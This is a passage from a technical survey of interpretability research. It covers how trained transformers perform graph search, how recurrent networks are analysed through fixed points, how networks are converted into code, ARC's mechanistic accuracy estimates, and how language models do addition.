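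To identify the merges, they changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the output. They then changed vertices and positions in the input to find what information each important attention step relied on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every vertex on the path to the final answer. This held for almost all inputs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. The trained networks might still use other rules of thumb alongside the merges.

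The networks did not always double the distance, because many merges used smaller sets than the largest available. Since the networks had more layers than they needed, training did not favor more efficient merging. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps also worked on look-aheads of 13 and 14 steps, but not on longer ones.

With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size increased. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the size at 31 vertices and varied the number of parameters. Bigger networks reached an early plateau sooner but needed no less training to get past it and solve the task.

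A three-layer network trained to write out the steps of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it is stuck and then backs up, learned to do so on every graph size tested but still struggled more as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples to learn this task, but not less computation. These results come from transformers trained only on graph search, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models, or a gradual increase in difficulty, might give a different result.

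### Distances in a spectral embedding

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) propose a different algorithm for shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. A transformer needed only two layers to reach 99.42% accuracy on new graphs. Heads in its second layer attended to the edges touching the current node and to those touching the target.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the first layer represents edges as points in a space, with edges that are near each other in the graph placed close together. They compare this with a standard construction from graph theory that uses the line graph, which has one point for each edge of the original graph and connects two points if their edges share a node. The normalised Laplacian is a matrix that describes the line graph, and its eigenvectors give each edge a set of coordinates. To find a path, their algorithm repeatedly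 takes the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target.

In a chain of nodes 1 to 5, the first useful eigenvector gives the four edges the coordinates 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1. From node 3, the algorithm can take the edge at 0.71 or the edge at −0.71. The edge to the target, node 5, is at −1, so the algorithm takes the closer edge, at −0.71, and moves to node 4.

Distances between the network's representations of edges correlated at about 0.9 with distances in the spectral space, for networks with one, two or four heads. This is limited evidence for spectral coordinates, because edges that are close in the graph are also close in the spectral space, so a network that stored ordinary graph distances would probably show a correlation too. Cohen and colleagues did not alter the proposed coordinates inside the network to see whether its path changed.

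The algorithm, run without the network, found 99.32% of shortest paths. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and more were used for the rest. The number of coordinates seems to have been chosen by checking when the algorithm succeeded, which would inflate the 99.32% figure.

They also predicted that the network's vectors would need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges (up to 45). Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. This result fits the spectral account, but it also fits any account in which the network stores separate information about each edge. The attention patterns and the distance-like embedding are reasonably well supported, but the claim that the network computes a spectral decomposition is still a hypothesis.

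### The value of depth and written steps

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove how much a second layer helps with depth-first search when the network writes out every move. They measure a layer's size as the number of heads times the width of its vectors times the number of bits in each value. On dense graphs with N nodes, a single layer needs a size at least proportional to N², even just to find the one edge leaving a given node. Two layers can carry out the whole search with a size proportional to N log N.

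The second layer helps because the two nodes of an edge arrive as separate tokens. The first layer can combine them, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, and the second can then look up edges by their starting node. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, one head in the second layer raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels those of children already visited. Another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back to the previous node.

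Further layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network that can recognise a branch leading to the goal within

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. Three layers see 2 steps ahead, six see 9, and ten see 129. The construction doubles the stored sets of reachable nodes at each additional layer, much like the merging that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks. But seeing further does not guarantee a shortest path, or even a shorter search, because the network takes any branch that reaches the goal within its range.

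A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way. One head is enough to write the path from the goal to the root. To give the path from the root to the goal, the network writes the goal-to-root path first and then reverses it, which takes a second head. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the network is going up or down the tree.

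This is consistent with Ma and Sojoudi's result for a single layer, because Yang and colleagues supply both ends of each edge in one vector, so their network doesn't have to join them. For a goal eight edges below the root, Yang and colleagues' network writes eight steps up and eight down. A network that climbed internally at one edge per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues' does, would need nine layers: one to join the ends of each edge and eight to climb. Full doubling would need only three merges, but the network would have to store many partial paths at once.

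Both papers also prove that gradient training can reach their solutions, and that these solutions work on trees or graphs absent from training. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer in their proof and train only the second layer's attention scores, starting from specially chosen values. All their training examples are relabelled versions of one small graph. Saparov and colleagues trained every layer on varied graphs, so the difficulty they observed does not contradict the proof. The difficulty may come from learning the layers together, which the proof does not cover.

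## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent network applies the same update to its hidden state at each step of its input, so researchers can study that update to work out where the state goes after many steps. Because the update rule is fixed, the network is a dynamical system, and mathematicians have standard tools for analysing those.

### Fixed points and the motion around them

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining trained networks by finding their fixed points and studying how nearby states move. If F(h) is the state that follows h while the input stays constant, they look for states that minimise

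q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²,

which is zero only at a fixed point. (Their networks change continuously instead of in steps, but the method is the same.) They start from many states that the network visits during its task and adjust each one to reduce q. Running the network forward would find only the stable fixed points, which attract nearby states. Minimising q also finds unstable fixed points, as well as slow points, where the state barely moves.

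Near a fixed point, the update is approximately linear. A small displacement d from the fixed point becomes Jd after one step, where J is the matrix of F's derivatives there. Along certain directions, J multiplies the displacement by a number called an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks the displacement to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, so the network loses that information. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves the displacement, so the network can use that direction as memory. An eigenvalue of 1.1 grows it to about 2.6 times its size in ten steps, so a small initial difference can determine the network's decision. Pairs of complex eigenvalues rotate the state and produce oscillations.

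One neuron is enough to store a bit. Suppose its update is

new h = tanh(2h + 3x),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the input x is zero except for occasional pulses. Without input, the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue is 0.17 at the outer two, so they are stable, and 2 at the middle one, so it is unstable. The table shows what happens when the neuron is at −0.96 and receives a positive pulse lasting one step.

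| Size of pulse | After the pulse | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.69 | −0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The smallest pulse leaves the state just below zero, and the state falls back to −0.96. The other two pulses push it above zero, which flips the bit.

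### Three bits of memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. It had three inputs and three outputs, and each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs.

Three separate copies of the neuron above would solve this task. Each has three fixed points, so together they have 27. Eight are stable, one for each possible memory, and form the corners of a cube. Another twelve, one on each edge, have one neuron at its unstable point. These are saddle points, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. The remaining seven have two or three unstable directions.

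Training produced a similar arrangement in the network. Starting from 600 states, Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and matched the eight memories, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction each. A cube has only 12 edges, so some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

To test whether the network uses the saddles, they varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 for one switch, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory. Above a certain pulse size, the state crossed to the new memory. The saddle therefore marks the boundary between keeping the old memory and switching to the new one.

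Slow points can be as useful as true fixed points, because a network only has to hold a memory for as long as the task requires. Sussillo and Barak trained another network, with 100 units, to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size within a range. The network had to store two continuous values, and its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. They then replaced the network's update with the linear approximation at the nearest slow point. The approximation stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error was 0.074 when moving the previous pulse into the older one's place.

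### Different activity, similar fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks trained on the same task share these arrangements. For each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 random seeds for every combination of four recurrent architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

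They first measured how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. On a task that requires adding up one of two noisy signals, trained ReLU networks were closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. Similar activity may therefore reflect a shared architecture and nonlinearity more than a shared computation.

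For the memory task, they also drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows giving the probability that a state starting near one fixed point ends up at another. These graphs were very similar across architectures and nonlinearities, so the networks seem to switch between memories in the same way even though their activity looks different.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the others, which made up less than 10% of the total. The agreement was also weaker on the task with noisy signals, where the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinearity and the more complex architectures spread the running total over more directions than the simplest one did.

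### A line of fixed points for sentiment

The method has also worked on a task with no exact rule. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to decide whether a review is positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve from negative to positive.

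Words such as "great" push the state towards the positive end, and words such as "horrible" push it the other way. Neutral words barely move it. Between these pushes, the state stays roughly where it is, because the eigenvalue along the curve is close to 1. An eigenvalue λ gives a memory that lasts about

τ = 1/|ln λ|

words, the time it takes a displacement to shrink to 37% of its size. At the fixed points, the longest memory lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review has about 175 words. Over that distance, a memory with τ = 1,000 keeps 84% of a word's effect and one with τ = 100 keeps 17%, so only a few directions can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

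The network therefore mostly counts positive and negative words. Networks of all four architectures, trained on three sets of reviews, nearly always used the same mechanism. But counting ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". On the Yelp reviews, the LSTM scored 95.1%, compared with 93.4% for a model that only counts words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an unidentified mechanism for negation accounts for some of the difference. On film reviews from IMDB, the word-counting model did better than all the recurrent networks.

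### When linearisation misleads

A linear approximation can be accurate for one step and still fail over a whole sequence. In the sentiment networks, the approximation's error in the next state was about 10%. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran it for many steps, the errors accumulated and its path diverged from the network's. The approximation also classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem was the approximation rather than linear models in general.

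Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, also point out that when a network has many fixed points, it can be unclear which one to linearise around for a given state. The nearest is the usual choice, but it may not be the right one.

The other problem is that the theorem that justifies linearisation doesn't apply when an eigenvalue has size exactly 1. For example, the updates h − h³ and h + h³ both have an eigenvalue of 1 at zero, so the linear approximation predicts that a state of 0.1 won't change. The first update moves it to 0.099 and the second to 0.101, and with repetition the first state shrinks while the second grows. Long memories depend on eigenvalues close to 1, so errors might be expected here, although Smith and colleagues note that this has not caused major trouble in practice.

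Smith and colleagues addressed the accumulating errors by training a recurrent network together with a linear approximation of it, using a third network to compute the point around which to linearise. The approximation then followed the recurrent network through whole sequences with much less error. On the three-bit task, however, the joint training changed the network's solution to one with eight marginally stable fixed points. The same change occurred when they started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The method can therefore produce a network that is easier to explain without explaining the original one.

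### Converting hidden states into code

If a network's hidden states fall into a limited number of groups, researchers can write its update as a table and look for a formula that fits. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduced MIPS, a system that automates this to convert trained recurrent networks into Python programs.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on the test data. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, for example by choosing coordinates in which the hidden dimensions interact as little as possible. This makes the final code easier to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, simplification led to a program that stored those numbers and added them up, whereas the code produced without it contained unexplained constants such as 198 and 483.

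Next, MIPS tries to interpret the hidden states as integers or bits. Suppose a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the states can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. For bits, MIPS tries every labelling of the clusters of states and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 labellings, but sixteen have about 21 trillion, so this step would not scale to many bits.

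For binary addition, the network reads one digit of each number at a time, units first. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as an output bit and a carry bit. If c and d are the incoming digits and b is the carry, the program computes

output = b XOR c XOR d, new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

For 3 + 3, each number is written as 1, 1, 0, with the units digit first. The outputs are 0, 1, 1, which is 6, and the carries are 1, 1, 0. This is the standard method in simple adding circuits. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that the program works for any two binary numbers, including ones longer than those in the training data.

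MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Twelve of the 32 only repeat a recent number or add up the last few. Michaud and colleagues had already removed every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed at the extraction stage. GPT-4 Turbo, which they tested in January 2024, wrote correct programs for 30 tasks from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

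| Type of task | Solved by MIPS | Not solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running sum with a modulus | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| Parity | Last 2 or 3 bits, all bits | Last 4 bits |
| Comparing numbers | Whether the last two are equal | Running minimum and maximum |
| Patterns in the whole sequence | – | Majority, palindromes, balanced brackets |

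Some failures were due to noise. If a few entries in the extracted table are wrong, no simple formula fits the whole table, although a person might still recognise the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous values, so its states did not form the separate groups that MIPS requires.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC uses a different standard for an explanation. A good explanation should bring a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy close to the real accuracy. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's weights, not from its performance on sampled inputs. For example, before looking at the weights, one might make the crude mechanistic estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

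ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by about 0.2.

The other way, surprise accounting, measures how much remains unexplained. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise. ARC adds the surprise of every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on to any surprise left in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. It counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

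### Ten parameters

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small networks, has four families of tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one it describes has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, so its task is to find the position of the smaller one.

In a version that ARC wrote by hand, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the network reads x₀ and then x₁. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the logit for the other position is the negative of that. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the logits are 2 and −2. The network correctly outputs the first position, which holds the smaller number.

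The trained network only approximates this. Since it uses ReLU and has no constant terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges around the origin, and the network is linear in each. In every wedge, the difference between its logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. ARC proved that the network is always right in four of the wedges. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is always right in them only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

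This difference tilts the network's decision boundary away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, or 1/2,048 in total. The inputs come from a normal distribution, so every direction is equally likely. The error rate is therefore about

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be this precise.

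The explanation carries about 40 bits of surprise:

| Fact checked in the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |

The near-equality accounts for the most bits because it would be very unlikely by chance. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC has not measured this optimisation directly, so its claim of full understanding depends on this judgement.

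### Thirty-two and 432 parameters

Checking every linear region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less certain that it fully understands this network. Still, the analysis helped ARC write a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

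The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Besides its two running-maximum neurons, ARC explained three neurons that compare the latest number with a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave one recent number out of the maximum.

| Number left out | Maximum of the rest | Neuron's value (maximum minus 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
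| 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |

Leaving out 8 lowers the maximum, so 8 is the largest number, and the new maximum, 6, is the second-largest. ARC extended this idea in a handwritten network with 22 neurons, which leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handwritten one. It also could not account for the small errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the 95.3%, and it has challenged other researchers to produce one that matches sampling.

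Ablation would be an easier test to pass. When researchers ablate one part of a network, the rest keeps running, including unexplained parts such as the 79 neurons without formulas in Nanda and colleagues' network. A mechanistic estimate can't rely on unexplained parts, because the calculation has to include every part that affects the accuracy. An explanation also can't succeed by listing thousands of separate facts, since surprise accounting adds each one to the total. Unlike a compact proof, an estimate doesn't require worst-case assumptions about small errors. But it doesn't have to be readable, and ARC concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

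Others have since made some progress on the 432-parameter network. One informal analysis describes four of its neurons as a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network becomes 100% accurate when all but the two largest inputs are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. It also found that almost every ablation sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the network uses all its neurons but does not show what each one does. Both analyses rely partly on patterns measured in the network's activity, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive those patterns from the weights.

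## Arithmetic algorithms in pretrained language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, without training on a complete addition table. Ordinary addition also differs from the modular addition that small networks are trained on because the answer doesn't wrap around. A model that represented numbers only as points on one circle would lose information about their size.

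Most studies of pretrained models use numbers that are each a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step, as the networks that add modulo 113 do.

### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. They then applied the model's output matrix to the result of each attention and MLP layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answers each layer made more likely.

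Some layers raise the logits of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raise the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as the answer when divided by some small number. For example, for 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers. A Fourier transform of the logits has strong components at long periods and at a few short ones, about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

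The long and short waves complement each other. A cosine with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.00007 lower at 109, so it barely separates the two, but it falls to 0.35 at 208. A cosine with a period of 2 clearly separates 108 from 109 but has the same value at 108 and 208.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. They counted periods up to about 10 as short. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

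| Waves removed | From attention only (%) | From MLPs only (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.12 | 35.89 | 5.94 |
| Short periods | 78.36 | 98.10 | 27.08 |

Without low-frequency components in the MLPs, the model still predicted the last digit correctly but made errors of 10, 50 or 100. Without high-frequency components in attention, it missed by less than 6. The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the answer's size. Attention supplies more of the information about the remainder, but the MLPs must also contribute, because removing high-frequency components from both reduces accuracy much more than removing them from attention alone.

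Pretraining seems to provide the short waves through the embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy but had no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from random weights. When they gave it fixed, pretrained number embeddings and trained the rest from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs.

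This experiment doesn't show how a model adds without fine-tuning, but Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 with only four worked examples in the prompt. They found waves with similar periods in the outputs of both models' layers. They also found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10, though missed carries would produce such errors too.

### Numbers on a helix

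In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" approximates a model's representation of a number with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number traces a line, and each cosine-sine pair traces a circle. Combining the line with any one of the circles makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the helix with period 10, the numbers 27 and 37 are at the same angle but at different heights.

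In their account, the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 38, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles 97.2° and 136.8° add up to 234°, the angle for 65. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, so the period-10 circle gives the last digit with a much wider margin for error.

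To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the first number changed, then patched in activations for the original number. Patching in the full activation at that number's token raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34, while patching in only the helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

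GPT-J computes the sum in stages across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average values, the model still answered 80% of the questions. Replacing the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of that performance.

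Like Nanda and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm. But finding a helix for the sum is weak evidence for this, because any method that gets the sum right could produce the same helix. For example, the Pizza algorithm also ends with a point for the sum on each circle. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum accounted for less of the model's behaviour, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

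Their account does help explain GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that missed carries didn't cause them. The logits usually had a strong wave with period 10, so answers 10 away from the correct one also scored highly. A general tilt towards smaller numbers would explain why low answers were more common than high ones.

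A model could in principle add numbers as positions on a line instead of on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and used it to add. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but for answers up to 100 this method got fewer than 20% of the sums right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. The method does poorly because errors that are small relative to the whole line are still large compared with the distance between neighbouring numbers.

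### Neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every answer. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the operands and answers ranged from 0 to 1,000.

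One neuron in layer 24 responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. Each neuron also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

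Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer. They then compared the inputs that activated each neuron with the inputs that a candidate rule selects. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implemented at least one rule.

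They report that the circuit they started from, which includes attention heads and whole MLPs, accounts for 96% of the model's performance on questions the model answers correctly. This figure comes from dividing the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, so it can stay close to 100% even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit. It does not mean that the heuristic neurons alone get 96% of answers right.

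Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics more directly with two ablations. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy on questions the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other questions usually fell less. In the second, switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same question lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The researchers conclude that the heuristics explain most of the accuracy, but these tests do not measure the exact share.

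The ablations show that the neurons matter, but not how they detect their patterns. A neuron can detect whether a difference is large from a weighted sum of the two numbers. Detecting the difference's last digit is harder because it depends on the combination of both numbers' last digits. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" therefore works only if the network has already done part of the arithmetic. The heuristic and helix accounts both leave this step unexplained.

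Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics through Pythia-6.9B's training. The heuristics were already the main source of accuracy at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest analysed checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well. The final set of neurons developed gradually. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, unlike in grokking, where a general circuit replaces memorised answers.

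### Whether the accounts conflict

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes addition as two parallel paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. For 15 + 93, if one path narrows the sum to between 104 and 113 and the other gives a last digit of 8, the answer must be 108, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 8. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises the two paths as separate coarse and fine-grained processing.

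This division closely resembles the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL, and both fit the description of heuristics. A neuron that receives a wave with period 10 and fires only near its peaks might respond to 8, 18, 28 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call its input a wave, while Nikankin and colleagues would call its output a rule about the last digit. A neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 could similarly be responding to the peak of a longer wave.

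In small networks, neurons that each follow a simple rule can together carry out an algorithm that researchers can write down. McCracken and colleagues found that in networks trained on modular addition, each neuron gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network adds up these scores. Finding neurons with simple rules therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an algorithm.

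Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules. GPT-J's neurons give some support to the first view, because their fitted inputs depend mostly on the two numbers separately in layers 14 to 18 and mostly on the sum in later layers. A stronger test would replace the representation of the sum between these stages and check whether the later neurons switch to the rules that fit the new sum.

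The studies' findings also seem to conflict on the role of attention. It supplied much of the remainder in GPT-2-XL but mainly copied information in the larger models. In GPT-J, five of the 20 most important heads pass the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, its attention could be passing on a remainder that its MLPs computed.

### The same calculation as symbols, text and code

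Naganna and colleagues tested whether heuristic neurons serve the same function when a calculation is presented as an equation, a word problem or Python code. They used three Llama 3 models and calculations with answers from 0 to 999. The form can greatly affect accuracy. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model got 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications right as code, 75.4% as equations and 65.3% as word problems.

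For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by importance, then selected those that ranked highly in all three forms. With attention and the earlier layers left intact, the neurons shared among the top 100 to 500 in each layer were enough to bring the correct answer's relative logit close to normal for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced this logit.

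Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

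However, the two runs used the same numbers, so the successful run had already computed the correct answer for the failed run. The copied neurons are in the later layers and help produce the answer, so the experiment may have simply transferred that answer. The result is good evidence that the three forms use compatible neurons near the output, but weaker evidence that they compute the answer in the same way.

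The neurons' labels support the idea that waves and heuristics overlap. For addition written as equations, 808 shared neurons responded to digit patterns in the result, 596 to its remainder and 387 to its range, with some neurons in more than one group. Remainders are periodic by definition, and so are patterns in the last digit. But the labels are not very stable, since on average across the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly matching labels in all three forms. Addition had the highest share, at 53.9%.

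### A model in which waves explain less

Juan and colleagues tested the wave account in a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, which writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it addition and subtraction questions, as text or as images, with numbers and answers from 0 to 99. They searched layer 43 of 48 for a small set of directions that control the answer and found 22. When they copied the values along these directions from one run into a second, the model gave the first run's answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the operation and the question's format.

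They then copied only the 11 directions that best matched waves. This gave about 23% of the full effect in Gemma4-12B-it, compared with about 84% in Llama3.1-8B. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 11 directions came from a full set of 22 in Gemma4-12B-it and 16 in Llama3.1-8B. The models also differed in a second test, which changed the waves to those of a chosen number. That number became the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama3.1-8B and about 5% in Gemma4-12B-it, which is close to chance.

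Gemma4-12B-it arranges numbers in a circle by their last digit, so the waves are present, but on their own they have little effect on the answer. One possible reason is that the model writes digits separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected models that split numbers into digits to need other algorithms. But the experiment compares only two models, which differ in many ways, so it can't identify the cause.

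Juan and colleagues also asked whether text and images share a representation of number. For the same operation, when they applied directions learned from text to images, or the reverse, they recovered 53.2% of the effect on average. After a rotation and a change of scale, they recovered 91.4%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images but orients the arrangement differently. A search for individual shared directions or neurons could miss much of this similarity.

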